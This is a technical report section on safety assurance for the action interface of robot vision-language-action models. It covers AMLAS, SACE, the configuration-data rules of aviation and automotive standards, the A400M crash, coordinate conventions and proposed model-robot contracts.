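*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The six stages of AMLAS are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

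Their main example is a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. One safety requirement is that the detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. This creates a problem of units, because developers measure such detectors by how well the predicted box overlaps the real one in the image, not by distance in metres. They therefore have to show that their overlap threshold guarantees the 1.2 metres.

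The same reasoning applies to robot actions. In the earlier worked example, a change of 1 in the model's output moves the arm 42.5 mm, so a tolerance of 10 mm per step corresponds to an error of about 0.24 in the output. This test threshold is valid only for the mapping used to calculate it. If the installation uses a controller scale of 0.2 m instead of 0.05 m, a model that just meets the threshold can be 40 mm off.

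The deployment stage has four activities:

1. **Record the assumptions.** The team writes down what has to be true of the deployed system for the model to stay safe. Paterson and colleagues mention the computing hardware, the type of sensors, the supporting software libraries and the inputs that the model is likely to encounter.
2. **Validate the platform.** The team compares the real hardware and software with the recorded assumptions. If something differs, it has to show that the system still meets its safety requirements.
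3. **Test the integration.** The team writes a plan with the tests, the expected results and a justification that the tests are sufficient, then runs them and records the results.
4. **Build the argument.** The team fills in a standard argument pattern with this evidence. The pattern has separate claims for differences in the platform, integration testing and monitoring during use.

In the stop-sign example, the developers train the detector with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, but the car's computer needs a lighter version with less precise weights. They repeat the verification tests on that computer to check that the detector is still good enough.

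A robot team could do the same and still miss a wrong mapping. If the team compares the model's raw outputs on the two computers, the test passes even if the normalization statistics are wrong. To catch the error, the team has to compare the commands that reach the controller.

Paterson and colleagues describe integration as connecting the model's outputs to traditional software that produces the system's outputs. The action interface fits this description well, so an assessor can reasonably treat it as part of the deployment stage. But the assumptions that Paterson and colleagues suggest recording do not include units or output scaling.

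The stage applies again whenever a team updates the component. It isn't clear whether a change to unnorm_key alone would count as an update, either here or under the Singapore and ASTM white paper, which calls for validation after every update.

AMLAS also wasn't designed for VLA models. It is mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction, and Paterson and colleagues say their primary concern is traditional components, not generative AI such as large language models. Developers usually train VLA models by supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, but many of these models are built on language models, and they output actions.

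### Learned controllers and whole systems

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for models that learn to control something by trial and error. The developer writes a training plan, which might include design decisions about how the system carries out actions. This optional item is the closest any of the York methods comes to mentioning the action mapping.

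The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The model sets a unitless speed between −1 and 1 for each wheel. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real vehicle someone has to decide what a speed of 1 means, and the safety results depend on that choice. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and it averaged 15.5 in 500 verification trials. If the real wheels turned at half the simulated speed and the vehicle followed the same path, the average would rise to 31 with no change to the model.

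The example stops before deployment. When the vehicle started close to an obstacle, it reached its goal in 57.6% of trials, below the required 60%, so the developers would have to return to an earlier stage. Imrie and colleagues leave tests on a physical robot to future work, so their deployment stage hasn't yet been applied to a real controller.

SACE, the companion method, covers whole autonomous systems. Its current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), divides a design into tiers. For a self-driving car, these could be the whole car, then sensing, control and actuation, then individual components. The safety case needs evidence that the system meets each tier's safety requirements, and the test plan must justify the claim that the test environment represents real operation.

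Two of its notes apply closely to action mappings. One warns that errors are more likely when a design moves from a logical architecture to a physical one, as when a robot project turns "shift the gripper to the left" into a number for a particular controller. The other suggests a new guideword for hazard analysis, "Erroneous but Credible", for information that is incorrect but believable. Engineers apply guidewords to each part of a design to prompt questions about how it could go wrong. Seven numbers of ordinary size, decoded with another robot's statistics, are a good example of erroneous but credible information.

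However, SACE marks its requirements with "shall", and notes like these only clarify or advise. A team must look for hazardous failures at each tier, but it doesn't have to use the new guideword.

The boundary between SACE and AMLAS may be a bigger weakness. SACE stops at subsystem requirements, leaving learned components to AMLAS and other components to ordinary software and hardware development. The code that converts a model's output is ordinary software, but its scaling values come from training data. The software team can test that the code reads the file of scaling values correctly, and the machine-learning team can test the model, without either team checking that the file is the right one for the robot.

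### A safety argument for the action mapping

AMLAS's deployment pattern can hold an explicit argument about the mapping. Suppose the arm from the worked example shares a table with a person, and the risk assessment requires its gripper to stay at least 200 mm from the person's side during normal work. The main claim would be:

*The arm meets the 200 mm requirement when it runs this checkpoint through the installed action interface.*

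Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Place in AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| The installed mapping is the one the developers assumed when they tested the model | A comparison of the installed values with the recorded ones: percentiles of −0.8 and 0.9, a controller scale of 0.05 m, relative commands, the base frame and 20 commands a second | Assumptions log and platform validation report |
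| The installed chain turns known outputs into the right movements | Commands and measured movements for a set of test outputs | Integration test plan and results |
| The arm keeps its distance when the model controls it | Trials of the real task, including awkward starting positions, with the closest approach recorded | Integration test results |
| Nobody can change the mapping without the team noticing and repeating the tests | A record of changes, and an automatic comparison each time the robot starts | Monitoring during use |

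The integration test plan also has to justify the choice of test outputs. For movement along x, the correct chain gives these results:

| Model output | Correct movement | Movement if the software wrongly assumes a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −40 mm | −125 mm, or −50 mm if the controller clips its input |
| 0 | 2.5 mm | −40 mm |
| 0.5 | 23.75 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 1 | 45 mm | 45 mm |

A technician who tested only the largest output would find nothing wrong. The correct result for an output of 0 is a small movement, which looks like an error to anyone who expects the arm to stand still. If the plan doesn't state the expected result, someone might change a correct mapping.

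The claim about matching values is the weakest on its own, because it shows only that the installation agrees with the log. The log could be wrong, for example if the model's developer published percentiles from a different training run. The test with known outputs has the same weakness if the team calculates the expected movements from that log. Replaying an original training recording on the robot would provide more independent evidence, because the recording shows where the arm actually went.

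The distance trials don't depend on the log, but an arm can pass them by luck. An arm with slightly wrong statistics might stay 200 mm away in every trial but come closer when an object lies somewhere new. The argument therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

### Do general clauses already cover the mapping?

Supporters of general clauses can argue that a separate requirement for action mappings would add little. Anyone who follows AMLAS properly has to check the deployed software against the assumptions, test the integrated system and justify the tests. Hawkins and colleagues add verification at every tier. Because the mapping is part of the system under test, a serious mapping error should cause a test to fail, even if the standard doesn't mention the mapping.

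Tai's replays support this view. When the statistics were completely wrong, nearly all the replays failed, so even a short test on the real task would probably have exposed the error. With a quarter of the full error, 63% succeeded, but at that rate the chance of ten successes in a row is about 1%.

There is also a good reason to keep standards general. A list of named items would go out of date as models change, and teams might check the listed items without thinking further. Many models have no unnorm_key, and future ones may not use normalization statistics.

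The opposing argument is that people plan tests around the problems they have thought of. AMLAS suggests recording assumptions about things such as hardware, sensors and libraries. A team that checked these and found no differences could honestly report that its platform was valid, even though it had loaded the wrong statistics.

A mapping error can also go unnoticed when the pass mark is low. Ten successes in a row is a demanding test for a learned model, which often fails for reasons unrelated to mapping. The delivery vehicle in AMLAS-RL had to reach its goal in only 60% of missions. A robot whose success rate fell to 63% because of a mapping error would meet such a requirement, and its team would probably blame the failures on the model.

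Experts also overlook mismatched conventions in their own work. Imrie and colleagues use the code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but their printed formulas for checking the vehicle require outcome 2 in at least 60% of missions and outcome 3 in at most 10%. Read literally, the formulas require the vehicle to crash in most missions. The slip may be only in the printed formulas, since the reported results match the intended requirements, with 60.4% of missions reaching the goal and 5.8% ending in a collision. A reviewer can miss this kind of error when every number looks plausible.

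Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, that analysing components separately isn't enough, because a model that is harmless by itself can be hazardous once it controls motors. This supports system testing in general, but it also suggests that the connection between model and motors deserves separate attention.

The general clauses are probably broad enough to justify an assessor asking for evidence about the mapping, but they are less reliable at prompting anyone to ask. Naming the mapping wouldn't guarantee a check either, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed. Still, adding "units, scaling and reference frame of outputs" to AMLAS's suggested assumptions would take one line, and a team that saw it would have to write something about them.

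The table below shows how each document treats units, scaling and output interfaces. "Silent" means the document doesn't name these items, even if a general clause could cover them. "Unsettled" means the published scope doesn't show how the document treats them, so an assessor has to read the full clauses.

| Document | What it assures | Check in the deployed system | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A machine-learning component and its integration | Required: platform validation and integration tests | Silent |
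| AMLAS-RL | A learned controller | Required: integration tests | Recommendation: the training plan might cover how the system carries out actions |
| SACE | A whole autonomous system | Required: verification at each tier, in a representative test environment | Silent, with advice on believable errors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety functions that use AI, and AI-controlled equipment | Guidance only | Unsettled; a recommendation at most |
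| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | The same uses of AI as TR 5469 | Depends on the final clauses | Unsettled; could be a requirement |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 and 22440-3 | Guidance and examples for the same uses | Guidance only | Unsettled; a recommendation at most |
| UL 4600 | A whole autonomous product | The safety case covers the product in use | Unsettled |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in road vehicles | Depends on the full clauses | Unsettled |
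| ISO 21448 | The intended function of a road vehicle | Verification and validation of the function | Unsettled |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Reference controls on validation and deployment, which a company can exclude with reasons | Unsettled |
| European standards for the AI Act | High-risk AI systems and their providers' processes | Depends on the final clauses | Unsettled |

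## How cars, aircraft and railways verify configuration data

Standards for car, aircraft and railway software already require engineers to specify and verify data outside the program code. Manufacturers often install one program in many products and adapt it to each with a data file. For example, the file might hold an engine's calibration for its controller or a track layout for a signalling system. A VLA model's normalization statistics similarly adapt it to a robot arm.

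None of these standards is binding for industrial or home robots. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, DO-178C covers airborne software and EN 50716 covers railways. IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, but robot makers normally use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 instead. IEC 61508 also covers data only where they influence a safety function, and normalization statistics usually don't. An integrator can still use methods from all four standards.

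### Data as part of the software

The chip maker Analog Devices explains in *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices* that IEC 61508 defines software to include data. Annex G of Part 3 gives guidance on "data-driven" systems, whose designers build a general device that others then configure. The annex aims to prevent failures such as wrong engineering units, uncontrolled changes, incomplete data and contradictory values.

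The amount of checking depends on how much the data can change. For a device with a few settings, the team specifies each item, confirms that the running system contains the right data, validates all combinations and prevents later changes. For a device with many settings, the team also checks the data against rules and against reality, for example by confirming that a track database matches the actual track.

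The guidance for many settings fits normalization statistics better, but they have too many possible combinations to validate them all. An OpenVLA file has 12 percentiles that control the arm's movement, two for each of six numbers. Even if each percentile could take only ten values, there would be a trillion combinations. A robot team would have to validate the combination it installs and test the conversion software at the limits. Analog Devices expects the next edition of IEC 61508 to move data-driven systems to a separate Annex J without significantly changing the requirements.

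The car industry's rules come closer to the details of an action mapping. Part 6 of ISO 26262 has an annex on software configuration, Annex C, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) lists as normative. The annex separates configuration data, which determine what goes into the program when developers build it, from calibration data, such as an engine's idle speed, which they set afterwards. For both, the specification must give the valid values, purpose, range, scaling, units and any dependence on other data. A car maker therefore has to write down the unit of an idle-speed setting, but no robot safety standard has a heading that requires this for a VLA model's output.

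Railway standards call configuration data "application data". EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, lets a supplier develop a general signalling program once and then prepare data for each site. It has separate requirements for specifying, preparing, testing and validating those data. These requirements matter because a faultless program could still send a train into an occupied section of track if the data gave the wrong location for a signal.

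*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, isn't specific to one industry, so integrators can use it too. It lists properties that data may need for a system to be safe. Consistency includes the use of common units, traceability means the data can be linked back to their source, and fidelity is how well the data represent the real thing. The guidance is voluntary and supplements existing standards.

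### The aviation procedure

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets out the clearest procedure. Its term for configuration data is "parameter data item", and the file that engineers load into the aircraft is a "parameter data item file". The steps below combine clause summaries from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) with wording from the standard that the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) quotes in a paper on two objectives for data files. The Forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, and its papers are not official policy.

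1. The team plans how the software will use the data, how critical they are, and how to develop, verify, change and load them.
2. It defines the file in the software's high-level requirements. These give the file's structure, the attributes of each element (such as its permitted range) and, where applicable, its value.
3. It generates the file and loads it into the target computer.
4. It verifies the contents. The file must match the defined structure and contain no undefined elements. Each element must have the correct value, agree with the other elements and comply with its attributes.
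5. It shows that the verification covered every element, for example by linking each one to a test and a result.
6. It gives the file its own identification, lists it in the index of software versions, and confirms that it can regenerate the file from its archive.

The required effort depends on the software's level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Step 4 applies to levels A through D, but step 5 applies only to levels A through C.

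A range check alone doesn't satisfy step 4, because the value itself has to be correct. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of data that adjust a flight control system to an individual aircraft. The software usually checks that these data are valid, but an error within the valid range could still affect safety. Wrong normalization statistics could also pass a range check and affect safety.

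DO-178C lets a team verify a configuration file separately from the code if certain conditions are met. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes in the standard, tests must show that the code handles all values within the defined limits and copes with files whose structure or attributes are invalid. DO-178C also requires the team to be able to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, and to keep records that let it manage the file separately.

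Sometimes the values don't exist when the authorities certify the software. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes an engine controller with a pressure sensor that the factory calibrates individually. There could be thousands of calibration files, so nobody can review them all in advance. The authorities instead review the file's structure and the plan for filling it in, and the manufacturer checks each file when it tests the finished controller. If the values are known before certification, as with the definitions of messages on an aircraft's data network, any change requires an analysis of its effects, new verification and recertification.

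### The A400M crash at Seville

On 9 May 2015, an Airbus A400M military transport plane crashed near Seville during a test flight, killing four of the six people on board. A separate computer controlled each of its four engines. According to the BBC's *Fatal A400M crash linked to data-wipe mistake*, these computers used files called torque calibration parameters to interpret sensor readings of each engine's turning force. The files were different for each engine.

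Hepher (2017), in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, reported on extracts from the Spanish military investigators' confidential report. According to the extracts, a failed software installation had wiped the data files for three engines, and the upload that followed did not restore them.

The three engines got stuck at high power shortly after take-off. When the crew reduced power to level off, the engines dropped to idle and stayed there, leaving only one that responded. The computers were following a design meant to stop a single faulty engine from causing more damage, and its designers had not foreseen the same fault in three engines at once. Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe* adds that the cockpit gave no alert on the ground that data was missing, and that the first warning would come at 400 feet (about 120 metres).

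The engine software had no known bugs, according to Fortune (2015), so more testing of the program code would probably not have helped. A read-back would have shown the loss. In a read-back, a technician reads the data stored in each engine's computer after the last upload and compares them with the approved file for that engine. Checking only the file on the installation system could have missed the loss, because the data disappeared during installation. IEC 61508's guidance calls for confirmation that the right data exist in the running system, which a read-back provides.

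Airbus had reason to consider such a check, because the engine makers had warned it and the European Aviation Safety Agency in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data with no alert before take-off. The investigators found that the response was inadequate and that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis. The installation procedure included extra checks, but these appear to have failed, according to Reuters. An engine computer designed not to start without its calibration data would not have relied on anyone carrying out a check correctly.

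After the crash, Airbus told operators to check every engine control unit before the next flight, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Airbus confirms engine failure on military plane crash in Spain* (2015) reports. Airbus also introduced checks for later replacements of engines or control units.

Airbus and the engine makers disagreed about who should have installed the software. Airbus staff installed it using Airbus's systems, but the engine makers said their own staff should have installed it using theirs. A model developer and a robot integrator could similarly disagree about who should install a normalization file.

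Robots are more likely to have the wrong data than none. OpenVLA's code stops with an error if the selected statistics are missing, so it would catch a loss like the one at Seville. Loading another robot's statistics is more like loading a different engine's calibration file. The data is complete and in the right format, so a technician who reads it back will find the error only by comparing it with the correct file for that robot and model.

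### A normalization file as aviation data

The arm in the earlier worked example has lower and upper percentiles of −0.8 and 0.9 for movement along x, and its controller turns an input of 1 into 0.05 m. The table shows how the aviation checks apply to the arm's normalization file, which holds seven lower percentiles, seven upper percentiles and a mask of seven true-or-false entries.

| Aviation check | What the robot team does | Error it can catch |
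|---|---|---|
| Structure | Confirms that the file has the three lists of seven entries and nothing else | A missing value, or statistics for other robots |
| Attributes | Confirms that each lower percentile is below the upper one and that both are between −1 and 1 | Swapped lists, or values in millimetres |
| Correct value | Recalculates the percentiles from the training data with a separately written script | A lower percentile of −0.5 instead of −0.8 |
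| Consistency | Compares the file with the model's training record and the scale that the decoder expects | Statistics from the wrong dataset, or a decoder that assumes outputs from 0 to 1 |
| Coverage | Runs tests that use every entry | An error in a value that the other tests never used |
| Identification | Gives the file a version number and a checksum, and records which checkpoint and decoder it works with | An old file beside a new checkpoint |
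| Loading | Reads the file back from the robot's computer and compares it with the approved one | A failed update or an unrecorded edit |

Many OpenVLA configuration files would fail the structure check because they contain several blocks of statistics. Deleting the unused blocks would fix this and prevent the common mistake of selecting the wrong block with unnorm_key.

A test with an output of 1 checks only the upper percentile, because the decoder returns that value whatever the lower percentile is. If the file wrongly gave −0.5 as the lower percentile for x, this test would still return the correct 0.9. At an output of −1, the wrong file would give −0.5 instead of −0.8, a difference of 15 mm at the controller's scale. Two tests, one with every output at 1 and one with every output at −1, therefore cover all 12 movement percentiles. The gripper value should be unchanged in both tests.

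In aviation, a tool that fills in a data file needs formal qualification if nobody verifies the file afterwards, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. A tool that automates the verification also needs qualification, but under less demanding criteria. A robot team could apply the same principle to the script that calculates the statistics by using a second script to check the resulting file, so that a bug in the first doesn't reach the robot unchecked.

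The aviation rules also let airlines treat data as user-modifiable only if changes to it can't harm safety, among other conditions. If the same rule applied to robots, an integrator could let operators change unnorm_key only after showing that no available choice could make the arm dangerous.

Separate approval works for the decoder but not for the whole robot. If the team has tested the decoder with damaged files and with valid ones across the permitted range, it can install a new file without repeating those tests. But the new file changes how far the arm moves for the same model output, so the team still has to test the robot on its task. Using the file's statistics to scale the model's inputs would fail DO-178C's conditions for separate verification, because it changes what the neural network receives and nobody can verify all the resulting behaviour.

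### The problem of a correct value

The "correct value" check is the hardest to transfer. A surveyor can measure a track and an engine maker can measure torque on a test stand, so both can check their data against physical measurements. The value −0.8 is a percentile of one set of recordings. Different recordings of the same arm doing the same job would give a different percentile, so there is no true value to check it against.

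A trained checkpoint still has a correct set of statistics, the set used in training. Recalculating them can show that the installed file matches the training data, but not that the developer chose a good scale. The wider range that lowered scores in *FAN*'s tests would have passed every check in the table, and only tests of the robot's performance could show that it was a poor choice.

Car calibration suggests that a robot team can verify a scale even though there is no true value to compare it with. Engineers choose an engine's idle speed by weighing fuel use, emissions and smooth running, and ISO 26262 requires them to specify the permitted values and verify the ones they use. A robot team can do the same by recording why it chose a scale and testing the robot with it.

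The procedure also takes effort, even for companies used to certification. The Forum wrote its papers to answer questions from industry, and *基于 DO-178C 的参数数据项适航审定策略* (Zhong, Tan and Zhang, 2025) proposed a certification strategy to solve problems that Chinese software makers had with parameter data. A small robot integrator is unlikely to adopt the full set of plans, records and qualified tools. Deleting unused statistics, recalculating the rest and reading the file back from the robot would take much less work and catch many of the wrong-file errors in Tai's experiments.

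## Writing the interface specification

Aviation teams write a definition of a data file before they verify the file, and a robot team needs a similar document. An interface specification is a versioned record of every field of the action interface, from the order of the model's outputs to the controller's settings. It includes the settings that Tai counts as part of the policy, along with the checkpoint. Published conventions define some fields, mostly units and axes, and the team has to define the rest.

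### Published conventions

ISO 9787 is the international standard for robot coordinate systems. It dates from 2013, but its catalogue page, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2013), shows that a review confirmed it in 2025. The French edition, ISO's *Robots et composants robotiques* (2013), gives these rules, among others:

- All coordinate systems are right-handed.
- Positive rotations about X, Y and Z follow a right-hand screw.
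- Joint 1 is the one nearest the base, and the numbering continues towards the tool.
- The base frame's Z axis points away from the mounting surface, and its X axis points towards the middle of the robot's workspace.
- The Z axis of the flange points outwards, away from the arm.

These rules leave gaps. The clause on joints numbers them but doesn't set a positive direction for each one, so two robot makers can both follow it and still give the same joint motion opposite signs. The clause on rotations allows any combination of turns about single axes without fixing their order. For example, if a gripper pointing along Z turns 90° about X and then 90° about Y, it ends up pointing along negative Y. In the opposite order, it ends up pointing along positive X.

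For units, most teams can adopt REP 103, *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* (Foote and Purvis, 2010). It comes from the community around ROS, the open-source software that connects the programs on many robots. REP 103 uses metres, kilograms, seconds and radians, with x forward, y left and z up. Cameras can have a second frame, with z forward, x right and y down. REP 103 is informational, and its publisher, Open Robotics, allows other conventions if developers justify and document them.

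REP 103 recommends quaternions for describing rotations but doesn't specify the order of their four numbers. Some software puts the real part last, so "no rotation" is (0, 0, 0, 1). Software that puts the real part first reads the same numbers as a half turn about z.

ISO 9787 and REP 103 can also conflict. On an arm that hangs from a ceiling, the ISO base frame's Z axis points down at the floor, while z in REP 103 points up. A command to move 20 mm in positive z lowers the tool in the ISO frame and raises it in the REP 103 frame. A specification therefore has to name the frame and describe how the arm is mounted, as well as cite a standard.

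URDF (Unified Robot Description Format) is another ROS community convention. A URDF file lists a robot's rigid parts and joints, with each joint's axis, zero position and limits, using metres and radians. It is a good place to record joint directions, provided that the robot's controller uses the same ones. The basic format doesn't describe commands, so it can't show whether a command of 0.5 is a target angle or a change in angle. An extension for ros2_control, a set of ROS controllers, adds a record of whether each joint accepts position, velocity or effort commands.

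A URDF file can also help a team find errors in its training data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, replayed recorded joint positions on a URDF model and drew the result over the camera images. Human annotators then looked for recordings where the drawing didn't line up with the robot. A reversed joint or a wrong zero position would be easy to see this way.

The ISO 22166 series covers service robots built from modules. Part 1 (2021) contains general requirements, and Part 201 (2024) defines a common information model, a standard way to describe a module, including its inputs and outputs. Part 201 could be a useful template if an arm, a gripper and a VLA model come from three suppliers. It isn't a safety standard, and a factory arm falls outside its main scope.

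OPC UA for Robotics is an industry specification for exchanging data with robots of any make. According to the OPC Foundation's *OPC UA for Robotics* (2025), the current version is 1.02, released in September 2025. The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA ObjectTypes* requires a robot to report the position of each joint with a unit, and to give the range if the joint has physical limits. Reporting the load at the flange is optional. The data on the robot's safety state are for information only, so an integrator can't build a safety function on them.

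OPC UA has a formal conformance scheme that groups features for testing in a laboratory or with automated tools (SIST, 2026). For robots, the basic requirement in the OPC Foundation's *Profiles and ConformanceUnits* is that a client can read all the mandatory data. A robot can meet this requirement and still move the wrong way, because the test checks the data the robot publishes, not how it responds to a model's commands. Version 1.02 also lets a client load programs and start and stop the robot (Industrial Automation India, *VDMA OPC Robotics initiative*, 2025), but this is a much higher level of control than a stream of joint targets.

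Another industry project deals with commands more directly. Van der Hoeven reports in *PLCopen Opens Public Review of Updated Motion Control Part 4 Specification* that PLCopen, an industrial automation group, has released a draft for comment that aligns its motion-control specification with the Standard Robot Command Interface. The draft is for factory controllers that send commands to robots.

| Document | Status | Fields to take from it | What the team still has to define | Conformance test |
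|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9787 | International standard | Frames, rotation signs, joint numbering | Units, joint directions, order of rotations | No clause for one in the contents list of BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2015), the British edition |
| REP 103 | Community convention | Units, axis directions | Quaternion order, any exceptions | None |
| URDF | Community file format | Joint axes, zero positions and limits | The meaning of each command | None; software can check that the file is readable |
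| ISO 22166 | International standards | Layout for describing a module | The values for the particular model and robot | Depends on the full text of each part |
| OPC UA for Robotics | Industry specification | Units and ranges of reported joint positions | Everything about the model's outputs | Yes, for the data that the robot publishes |

ISO 9787, REP 103, URDF and OPC UA for Robotics have no field for normalization statistics, the scale of a model's outputs or the number of actions a robot executes per prediction. A team has to get these from the model's files.

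### What open robot-learning tools record

The files that come with MolmoAct2, a VLA model from the research institute Ai2, group several of these fields together. A user selects an entry in norm_stats.json with the norm_tag setting. According to Hugging Face's *MolmoAct2 Policy*, this loads the normalization statistics, a description of the robot, the camera order and the number of actions per prediction. This is safer than setting each one separately, because a user can't accidentally combine one robot's statistics with another robot's timing.

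MolmoAct2 also has a setting called control_mode, with values such as "absolute joint pose" and "delta end-effector pose". The software inserts this label into the model's prompt as text, so changing it does not by itself change how the controller interprets a command. An integrator who copies the label into a specification should confirm the controller's setting separately.

The version of MolmoAct2 for the SO100 and SO101 arms shows how much detail a specification needs. Its training data use the joint convention that LeRobot has since replaced, and Hugging Face warns that without a correction the arm may move in the wrong direction. The correction has two lists, one value per motor:

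- signs: 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1
- offsets in degrees: 0, 90, 90, 0, 0, 0

The lists don't specify the direction of the conversion. A comparison with LeRobot's formulas for old recordings suggests that they convert the arm's current angles to old ones by applying the sign and then adding the offset. Commands from the model need the reverse conversion. For the elbow, the software has to add 90° to the measured angle before passing it to the model, and subtract 90° from the angle the model outputs. If it added 90° both times, the elbow's target would be wrong by 180°. The shoulder's target would still be right, because its correction is the same in both directions.

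The specification should also record whether the checkpoint already includes the correction. Hugging Face's converted version does, so applying it again would return the shoulder to the uncorrected convention.

Some releases may omit the statistics. In *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a question on Hugging Face, a user who wanted to run π0.5 outside LeRobot couldn't find the means, standard deviations or percentiles for the robot's state or actions. The user listed the four files in the LeRobot release, which held the weights, the main configuration, and the preprocessing and postprocessing settings.

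The gap may be reasonable, because the release is a base model and a team that fine-tunes it can compute statistics from its own data. The user asked whether statistics from a version fine-tuned on LIBERO would work instead. Those statistics would be enough to check that converted software gives the same numbers as the original, but not to move a different arm.

The order of the outputs also needs a record, especially if one model controls many robots. LingBot-VLA 2.0, the model that Wu and colleagues built, uses the same 55 positions for 20 kinds of robot:

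| Part of the robot | Positions |
|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 |
| Tool positions and rotations | 14 |
| Grippers | 2 |
| Hand joints | 12 |
| Waist | 4 |
| Head | 2 |
| Movement of the base | 3 |
| Spare | 4 |

If a robot lacks a part, the software fills the positions reserved for that part with padding. An arm with six joints therefore leaves one of the seven positions for joints unused, and an integrator has to know which one.

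### Proposals for a contract between model and robot

Several research groups want to replace scattered settings with a formal contract, a fixed format that software can check before the robot moves. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando) proposes an Action Proposal Contract, which treats the model's output as a proposal that other software can reject. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) puts a validator between general-purpose language models and ROS robots. *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines standard interfaces for models, robots and benchmarks, so that a coding agent can connect them without writing new software for every combination.

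| Proposal | Fields it fixes | What it checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Proposal Contract | Task intent, skill, target state, preconditions, constraints, time-to-live, confidence, authority level, fallback and audit identifier | Separate software would approve, change or reject each proposal | No experiments |
| ROSClaw | Available tools, format of observations, safety policy and log | Speed against a limit, and each command channel against an approved list | 40 tasks and four language models; full tests on one robot and smaller ones on two others |
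| Nautilus | Format of observations and actions, control mode, benchmark criteria and software versions | Names and shapes of the data before launch, then a short communication test | Comparison with published scores on five sets of simulated tasks; trials on two real robots |

None of these checks is enough to catch a wrong unit. Suppose a model outputs seven joint angles in radians and the robot's controller takes degrees. Nautilus compares shapes, and the output and input both have seven numbers, so the mismatch would pass unless the team had added units to the format. Ando's ten fields include a target state and limits on speed and force, but no unit, reference frame or scale for any of them.

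ROSClaw's speed limit has a similar weakness. In tests on a small wheeled robot, the validator blocked commands above 1.0 m/s or 1.5 radians per second. A command of 0.5 m/s passes whether the wheels turn at the right speed, at twice that speed or backwards. For the simplest tasks, Cardenas and colleagues counted a command as successful if the logged value was within 10% of the target. This doesn't test the conversion from command to motion, though it is a reasonable way to compare language models, whose rates of proposing forbidden actions differed by a factor of up to 4.8.

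Nautilus has the most relevant evidence for action mappings. Jin and colleagues ran released models through their interfaces and found that most scores stayed close to the published ones. Tai's replays suggest that a badly wrong mapping would have lowered those scores sharply. A smaller error could still account for some of the remaining differences. The real-robot evidence is limited to one manipulation model on a Franka arm and one walking model on a Unitree H1 humanoid.

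Another approach is to stop the learned model from choosing coordinates. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026), a language model selects an object and a few bounded values, such as a tilt angle. Software checks the data types and ranges and confirms that the object exists. A conventional planner then works out the motion and checks it for collisions. On a real arm, the system succeeded in up to 80% of trials on pouring tasks and 90% on a grasping task, with ten trials per task.

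That design removes normalization statistics from the chain, but it gives up the direct control that a VLA model offers. It still needs a conversion from the camera's frame to the robot's. Hong and colleagues report that their calibration was accurate to one or two degrees in rotation. At half a metre, a 2° error moves a target by about 17 mm.

*Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), a white paper on reusable robot software, comes closest to naming the missing fields. It lists units, coordinate frames, timestamps, limits and failure states as things a contract between modules may specify. A practical specification would require those fields, have them compared before launch as Nautilus does, and add the expiry time and fallback from Ando's contract.

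### Choosing the control mode

A team that trains its own model must choose between absolute and relative commands, and between joint and tool commands. Wu and colleagues compared these options in July 2026 on four real-robot tasks. The average success rate was 33.7% with absolute joint positions and 55.0% with relative ones. They explain that relative targets are smaller and vary less, so the model learns local movements instead of the whole position of the arm. Across the four tasks, the standard deviation of the actions was about 0.80 for absolute positions and 0.28 for relative ones.

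Joint and tool commands averaged almost the same, at 55.0% and 56.0%, but their results differed widely on individual tasks. Joint commands were much better for scanning a barcode (58.7% against 24.0%), and tool commands were much better for squeezing ketchup from a bottle (81.7% against 41.7%). The comparison covers only one model and four tasks, so a team should test both on its own task if it can.

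Each choice also changes what a safety reviewer can check:

| Command | What becomes easier to check | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute joint position | Whether each target is within the joint's limits | One wrong value can request a large jump |
| Relative joint position | The largest joint speed, from the largest step and the command rate | Small errors can add up, and a repeated message can move the arm twice |
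| Absolute tool position | Whether the tool's target is inside a permitted zone | The result depends on the reference frame and TCP, and the elbow's position is uncertain |
| Relative tool position | The largest commanded tool speed | Errors can add up, and the frame and elbow remain a problem |

The elbow matters most on arms with seven joints. A tool's position and rotation need only six values, so these arms can usually reach the same tool pose with the elbow in many places. A reviewer who checks only the tool's path could miss an elbow that swings towards a person beside the robot.

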